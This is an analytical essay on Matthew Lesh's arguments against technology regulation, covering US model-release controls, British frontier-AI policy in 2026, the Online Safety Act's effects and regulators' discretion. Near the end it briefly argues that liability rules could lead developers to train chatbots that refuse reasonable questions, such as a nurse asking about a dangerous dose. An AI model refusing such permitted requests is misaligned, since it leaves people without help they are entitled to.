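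Events in the United States in June 2026 bear on both Lesh's fear of delay and his claim of powerlessness. An executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published that October, describes the result as licensing in practice.

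The 30 days of early access and the 19-day withdrawal are much shorter than the delays Lesh predicted, though a few weeks under an improvised system are a poor guide to a permanent agency. The events also count against the "largely powerless" claim, at least for the country where the leading companies are based. Free-market critics can now complain that Anthropic lost two products under a law designed for exports, whereas with a licence that had published tests and a deadline, a company would at least know what to expect. Gillespie argued in Reason that consumers would suffer most from the federal controls.

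### The case for more regulation

In their chapter, Ritchie and colleagues call for a British regulator for the companies that develop the most advanced models. The regulator would require these companies to avoid intolerable risks to society, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to officials and users. Companies would largely choose how to meet these duties. This is closer to supervision than to licensing, since they do not propose that every model wait for approval.

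Their main argument is that a model's developer can fix faults that its users cannot. A hospital that pays for access to a model cannot inspect its training or change it, while the developer can alter the training data or teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. If much of the economy comes to depend on a few models, one fault could also cause failures in many places at once, and governments regulate large banks for a similar reason. They disagree with people who would regulate only the uses of AI, arguing that other industries have rules at several stages. A manufacturer must build an aircraft to certain standards, the airline must maintain it and the pilot must fly it competently. They expect most of the economic gains to come from using AI, so they think modest duties on a few developers should do little to slow growth.

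Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir object that supporters of permissionless innovation frame any precaution as hostility to technology, according to *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, the Emotional AI Lab's summary of their 2021 white paper. They cite the EU's draft AI law as proof that a government can combine precaution with permissionless innovation. The draft banned a few practices, such as AI that manipulates people subliminally in harmful ways, but relied on voluntary codes and transparency for many other systems. Hogg (2025), in *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*, reported that Lord Holmes of Richmond, who has twice introduced an AI bill in the House of Lords, similarly called the choice between regulation and innovation a "false dichotomy".

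A free-market writer can grant that some rules help innovation and still argue that each new rule has drawbacks. The EU's AI Act supports this reply, because legislators added the duties for general-purpose models after Rosner and Bakir had praised the draft's light touch. In the New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025), Marina Jirotka and Keri Grieman, who favour clearer regulation, observed that Europeans were already discussing weaker enforcement and simpler requirements for smaller firms less than a year after the Act took effect. The comparison with aircraft is also open to challenge, because aviation regulators know what a safe aircraft is, while nobody has an equally good test for a general-purpose model. That uncertainty is a stronger objection to detailed rules than to making companies report accidents or protect their models from theft.

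These critics are answering a school of thought rather than Lesh by name. Rosner and Bakir wrote two years before his article, and Sam Leith does not mention him in the Spectator article *AI needs to be regulated*, which argues that society regulates anything that can do serious harm. The replies above are therefore ones Lesh could make, not part of an actual exchange.

The disagreement is also mostly limited to frontier models. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told the New Statesman that Britain should strengthen its existing regulators and avoid a sweeping AI law, which is close to Lesh's position, but he also supported a narrow bill on the safety of frontier models. Microsoft, like Ritchie and colleagues, would leave most uses of AI to existing law. Unlike Lesh, they all see a need for special rules for such models.

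### British law in late 2026

Britain still has no law of that kind. In February 2024 the Conservative government said all countries would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but it proposed none. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By mid-2025 it had not done so, as Ritchie and colleagues record. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had said Britain would test AI "long before we regulate".

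His successor, Andy Burnham, has put AI safety higher on the agenda without promising a frontier law. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026). Narayan claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law, since a developer who copies unlicensed work risks a civil claim but probably not prosecution. He added that British law contained "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". Lesh could not easily rely on the copyright restriction as a safeguard anyway, because his paper for Onward recommends removing it.

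On 18 November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pressed for stronger safeguards in *Guardrails for growth*. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models, make companies report incidents and stop a dangerous system. The committee argued that Britain would gain the full benefits of AI only if people trusted it, and that recent incidents with AI agents had damaged that trust. Lesh's preference for self-governance is hardest to defend on incident reporting, because OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after documenting it.

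On 30 November Burnham told MPs that nations must agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law, saying it could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). Lesh had similarly warned in 2023 that too much precaution could make Britain a backwater.

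Ministers are nevertheless seeking one significant new power. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October they proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause would not create a licence or a new regulator, but it would let officials act before anyone had shown harm. Lesh has criticised the Competition and Markets Authority for having powers of that sort.

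## What his work on the Online Safety Act implies for AI rules

Lesh has written much more about online speech than about AI, and some of his forecasts about it are now old enough to check. From 2019 he opposed the plans that became the Online Safety Act, a 2023 UK law, enforced by the regulator Ofcom, that gives online platforms duties to deal with illegal content and protect children. Lesh and Victoria Hewson, a colleague at the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), published their main critique, the IEA paper *An Unsafe Bill*, in June 2022, while the bill was still in Parliament. They argued that vague duties backed by large fines would make platforms overcautious, that the costs would fall most heavily on small firms, that Ofcom and ministers would gain too much discretion, and that the evidence for the measures was thin.

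The argument about caution depends on incentives. Platforms would have to act against posts they "reasonably consider" illegal, a much lower standard than a criminal court uses, and could lose up to 10% of their global revenue if they failed. Suppose a post earns a platform a penny in advertising, and leaving it up carries a one-in-a-million chance of a £1 million fine. The expected cost of the fine is £1, so the platform gains by deleting a post that is almost certainly legal. The example is exaggerated, because the duties concern a platform's systems, not each post. But a company will still tend to remove too much if it risks much more by removing too little.

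Lesh and Hewson objected that the secretary of state could direct Ofcom to change its codes of practice and could widen the definition of harmful speech with little scrutiny from Parliament. Lesh had already suggested a partial remedy in *In Harm's Way*, a paper on the draft bill with the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Online Safety Bill needs independent scrutiny to protect free speech*, Lesh and Barczentewicz argued that if ministers would not scrap the bill, they should at least appoint an independent reviewer, modelled partly on the official who reviews terrorism laws, and allow independent appeals against Ofcom's decisions.

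### What it costs to read the rules

The government expected the bill to cost businesses £2.5 billion over ten years, which Lesh and Hewson thought was too low. Its estimate for the cost of reading and understanding the rules was easy to dispute. The highest figure was £17.5 million over ten years for about 25,100 platforms, or £697 each. The government priced legal advice at £39.23 an hour, which is closer to what a lawyer earns than to what a law firm charges.

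For the smallest firms, the assumed cost was lower still. In the highest estimate, an employee on £20.62 an hour spends just over four hours reading the explanatory notes, the chief executive does the same at £38.96 an hour, and a lawyer advises for two hours. That comes to about £337. The average is higher because bigger firms have more readers, including some of the other staff at medium and large firms, who read for 30 minutes, and because the total includes tens of thousands of firms that read the notes and find that the law does not cover them.

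Suppose the lawyer charges £250 an hour. Two hours of advice cost £500, which brings the total to £758. If the firm needs ten hours, which is not many for a bill of more than 255 pages, the total is £2,758. That is almost 14% of revenue for a website that makes £20,000 a year, but 0.014% for a company that makes £20 million. The larger company will probably need more advice, but not a thousand times more.

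The example is sound, but reading the rules accounts for less than 1% of the government's £2.5 billion cost estimate. Officials expected platforms to spend far more on moderating content, and that cost rises with a platform's size. According to Iptegrity's *2 billion cost to British businesses for Online Safety Bill*, the government's earlier estimates ranged from £2,540 a year for a micro business with a high risk of illegal content to £13.4 million for a very large business. A cost that rises with size protects incumbents much less than a fixed one.

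### The 8 per cent claim

Lesh and Hewson also pointed to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that took effect in May 2018. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Online Safety Bill hands unprecedented censorship powers to Secretary of State*, the press release for their paper, cites a study as finding that the law cut smaller firms' profits by 8% but did not affect the profitability of large technology companies.

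*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared firms in industries that sold a lot to the EU with firms in industries that sold little, before and after enforcement began. The 8% that the press release gives for small firms is the study's average for exposed firms of all sizes. Firms with fewer than 500 employees did only about one percentage point worse than larger ones. The gap was wide only in technology, where small firms' profits fell by almost twice the average and large firms had no statistically significant loss. The figure for small technology firms would have supported the press release's argument better.

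The version published in a journal two years later supports the argument much less. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, left out EU companies and measured exposure by sales to consumers. They found no significant average effect on profits across the industries they studied. Among the technology firms most exposed to the law, profits fell by 2.1%, and the effect faded after about a year. Small firms did worse than large ones when the economists measured size by employees or assets, but not by sales. They also warned that their data over-represented large firms, and they did not claim to have shown that the law caused the losses.

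Lesh and Hewson could not have known this in 2022. But the column they cited, VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, already cautioned that some of the losses might be temporary and that the estimates left out any benefit to people who value their privacy. The research now supports the modest claim that a new rule costs technology firms something at first and probably costs small ones more.

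### What happened after 2022

The most disputed part of the bill, which never took effect, would have made the largest platforms assess and set terms for content that was legal but harmful to adults. After objections from MPs and free speech groups, ministers dropped these duties and instead required platforms to write clear rules on removing posts and apply them consistently (DSIT, *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill*, 2024). In November 2022 Lesh called the expected change "an important step in the right direction", though he thought the bill still threatened free expression, privacy and innovation (Institute of Economic Affairs, *Return of the Online Safety Bill*). Nobody can now check his predictions about the dropped duties, partly because critics like him persuaded ministers to abandon them.

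His forecast about age checks is easier to judge. *An Unsafe Bill* predicted that platforms would withhold potentially harmful material by default and that adults would have to prove their age to see it. The child protection duties took effect on 25 July 2025. Within days, Power's *Ctrl U* (2025) in the Spectator reported that social media companies had suppressed posts showing rioters fighting the police and had flagged posts about sexual attacks as pornographic. Big Brother Watch's *Labour can't ignore the Online Safety Act's harms* (2025) reported restrictions on Goya paintings and satirical posts about the prime minister. *The Online Safety Act Has Nothing to Do With Child Safety* (2025), published by the left-wing outlet Novara Media, also reported restrictions, on posts about Gaza and Ukraine and on forums about sexual assault.

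These reports are good evidence that platforms blocked lawful speech, as Lesh expected. But because they are collections of examples, they do not show what share of lawful posts platforms blocked, or how many adults proved their age and carried on reading.

Lesh and Hewson had also warned that some small and medium-sized overseas platforms would block British users rather than comply. Some services did withdraw, including hobbyist groups about hamsters, according to Novara Media. The notes to the Institute of Economic Affairs podcast *The UK Government Just Made a MASSIVE Mistake* also mention legitimate websites restricting access from Britain. They report a 1,400% rise in downloads of virtual private networks, which get around the checks by hiding a user's location.

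Ofcom's early enforcement of the age checks concentrated on pornography. On 31 July 2025 it announced investigations into four companies that ran 34 pornographic sites between them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Catching up on recent OSA developments* (2025). Four weeks later the American forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued in a US federal court to challenge the Act's reach abroad. Ofcom's choice of targets does not suggest that it was looking for struggling start-ups, but a small firm may still close because it fears a fine that Ofcom would never have imposed.

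### The argument over repeal

In August 2025 Lesh, by then at Freshwater Strategy, called for Parliament to repeal the Act. *Why the Online Safety Act is even worse than you think* (2025), spiked's interview with him, warned that further rules were coming. According to the Internet Society's *Briefing* (2025), more than 500,000 people signed a petition for repeal, which MPs debated that December. Byrne (2026), an opponent of the Act, reports in *Architect of the UK Online Safety Act Calls For Its Complete Repeal* that Nadine Dorries, the former culture secretary who had introduced the bill in the Commons, also called for repeal "in its entirety" in May 2026.

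Defenders of the Act stress the harms that Lesh thought the government had not demonstrated. In PoliticsHome's *Claims that Online Safety Act curbs free speech ring hollow*, a campaigner argues that repeal would ignore years of evidence on child exploitation and the promotion of suicide and self-harm. An analysis from the Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge accepts that platforms were bound to police posts too heavily, but considers the trade-off justified. It also argues that age checks can be worthwhile without being fully effective. This fairly answers the point about virtual private networks, since a check that stops most ten-year-olds is useful even if many sixteen-year-olds get past it.

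Some critics have also exaggerated what the law covers. Petley (2025) points out in *The press and the Online Safety Act* that the Act never mentions hate speech and contains almost nothing on disinformation.

The UK Government's *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024) defends the Act with a break-even calculation, estimating that it needs to prevent only 1.3% of online harms to cover its cost to business and government. That is a small share, but the calculation does not show that the Act prevents that much, and the result depends on the value officials put on each harm. Lesh and Hewson had complained that the 2022 assessment did not try to estimate the cost to innovation or competition. Their criticism of the evidence is still reasonable, although it applies equally to any confident claim that the Act does more harm than good.

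### Regulators that courts cannot easily overrule

Lesh returned to regulators' discretion in a paper on another bill, which gave the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) new powers over large digital companies. In *Digital Overload*, Auer, Lesh and Radic (2023) objected that the CMA would choose which companies to control, write separate rules for each, investigate breaches and impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover. A company could challenge these decisions only by judicial review, in which a court asks whether the regulator acted lawfully and followed the right procedure. Lesh and his co-authors wanted a full merits review, in which the court could also decide that the regulator had got the facts wrong.

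This complaint does not depend on the costs to small firms, because the bill covered only companies with turnover above £1 billion in Britain or £25 billion worldwide. The government answered that the CMA had the necessary expertise and that digital markets needed quick decisions. Lesh's *Unaccountable regulators must not be allowed to strangle innovation and investment*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, replied that the CMA could hardly be an expert in an entirely new system. It also cited an analysis by the law firm Linklaters suggesting that a merits review could be over 200 days faster on average, because the court can settle the matter itself instead of sending it back.

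### Which arguments carry over to AI

Mark Littlewood, then head of the IEA, drew the comparison with AI explicitly in The Times in October 2023. He predicted from the government's record on technology that Britain would start with balanced AI rules and then "apply a ratchet effect to become ever more risk-averse" (the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Mark Littlewood writes in The Times*). The Online Safety Act is mixed evidence for a ratchet. The bill grew by 110 pages between the draft of May 2021 and June 2022, but ministers exempted about 155,000 firms and dropped the duties on legal but harmful content. Britain had still not passed a law on frontier AI three years after Littlewood's article.

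Lesh himself has applied his complaint about the CMA to AI, but only on competition issues. Applying his other arguments to AI safety is an inference from his work, and some fit much better than others.

The argument about overcaution applies to rules on what a chatbot may say. If a developer risks a fine when its model gives dangerous advice but not when the model refuses a reasonable question, it will train the model to refuse more often. A nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous might then get no answer. The argument applies poorly to duties to test a frontier model, protect it from theft or report accidents, because a company that reports too many accidents wastes some officials' time but doesn't restrict what anyone can say.

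The argument about small firms depends on how many companies a rule covers. The Online Safety Act applies to thousands of small platforms, and a law on every business that uses AI would have the same problem on a larger scale. A law on frontier models would cover only a handful of rich developers. In 2021, Lesh recommended in *Written evidence submitted by The Adam Smith Institute* that Parliament limit the online safety bill to "Category 1" firms, which officials expected to include only about 20 platforms. A narrow frontier law would follow the same principle, so he would need a different objection to it, such as that licensing might harm future challengers.

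His warning that companies will avoid Britain also applies in part to AI rules. Lesh noted in the article on regulators that Meta had withheld its social network Threads from the EU because of the EU's digital markets law, so even a very large company may keep a product out of a market much bigger than Britain. A frontier developer could likewise withhold a new model from Britain. However, it would have more revenue to lose than a hamster forum and could more easily afford to comply.

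The argument against unchecked discretion is the one that best applies to AI, but it also raises a problem for Lesh's own position. *Digital Overload* compares the British bill unfavourably with the EU's Digital Markets Act because the EU law lists its requirements, while the British bill would let the CMA devise its own. Yet Lesh endorsed the AI white paper, which asked many regulators to interpret five broad principles. He could answer that the white paper gave them no new fines or powers, so a poor interpretation would do less damage. That answer would not apply to the power ministers sought in October 2026 to inspect AI companies and test their systems. Someone who shares his concern could still accept this power if Parliament defined its limits and let companies appeal on the facts. An urgent order to stop a dangerous system could take effect immediately and be appealed afterwards.

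His demand for evidence is harder to apply to AI. Fraud, bullying and exposure to pornography happen often enough for researchers to measure them before and after a law takes effect. Nobody can measure how often AI causes extinction, so a government that waited for such figures could never act in time. But Lesh and Hewson also asked for evidence that the proposed measures would achieve their aims, and a government can provide that for AI. If it required safety tests, for instance, it could publish how many dangerous faults the tests found and how many were discovered only after release.
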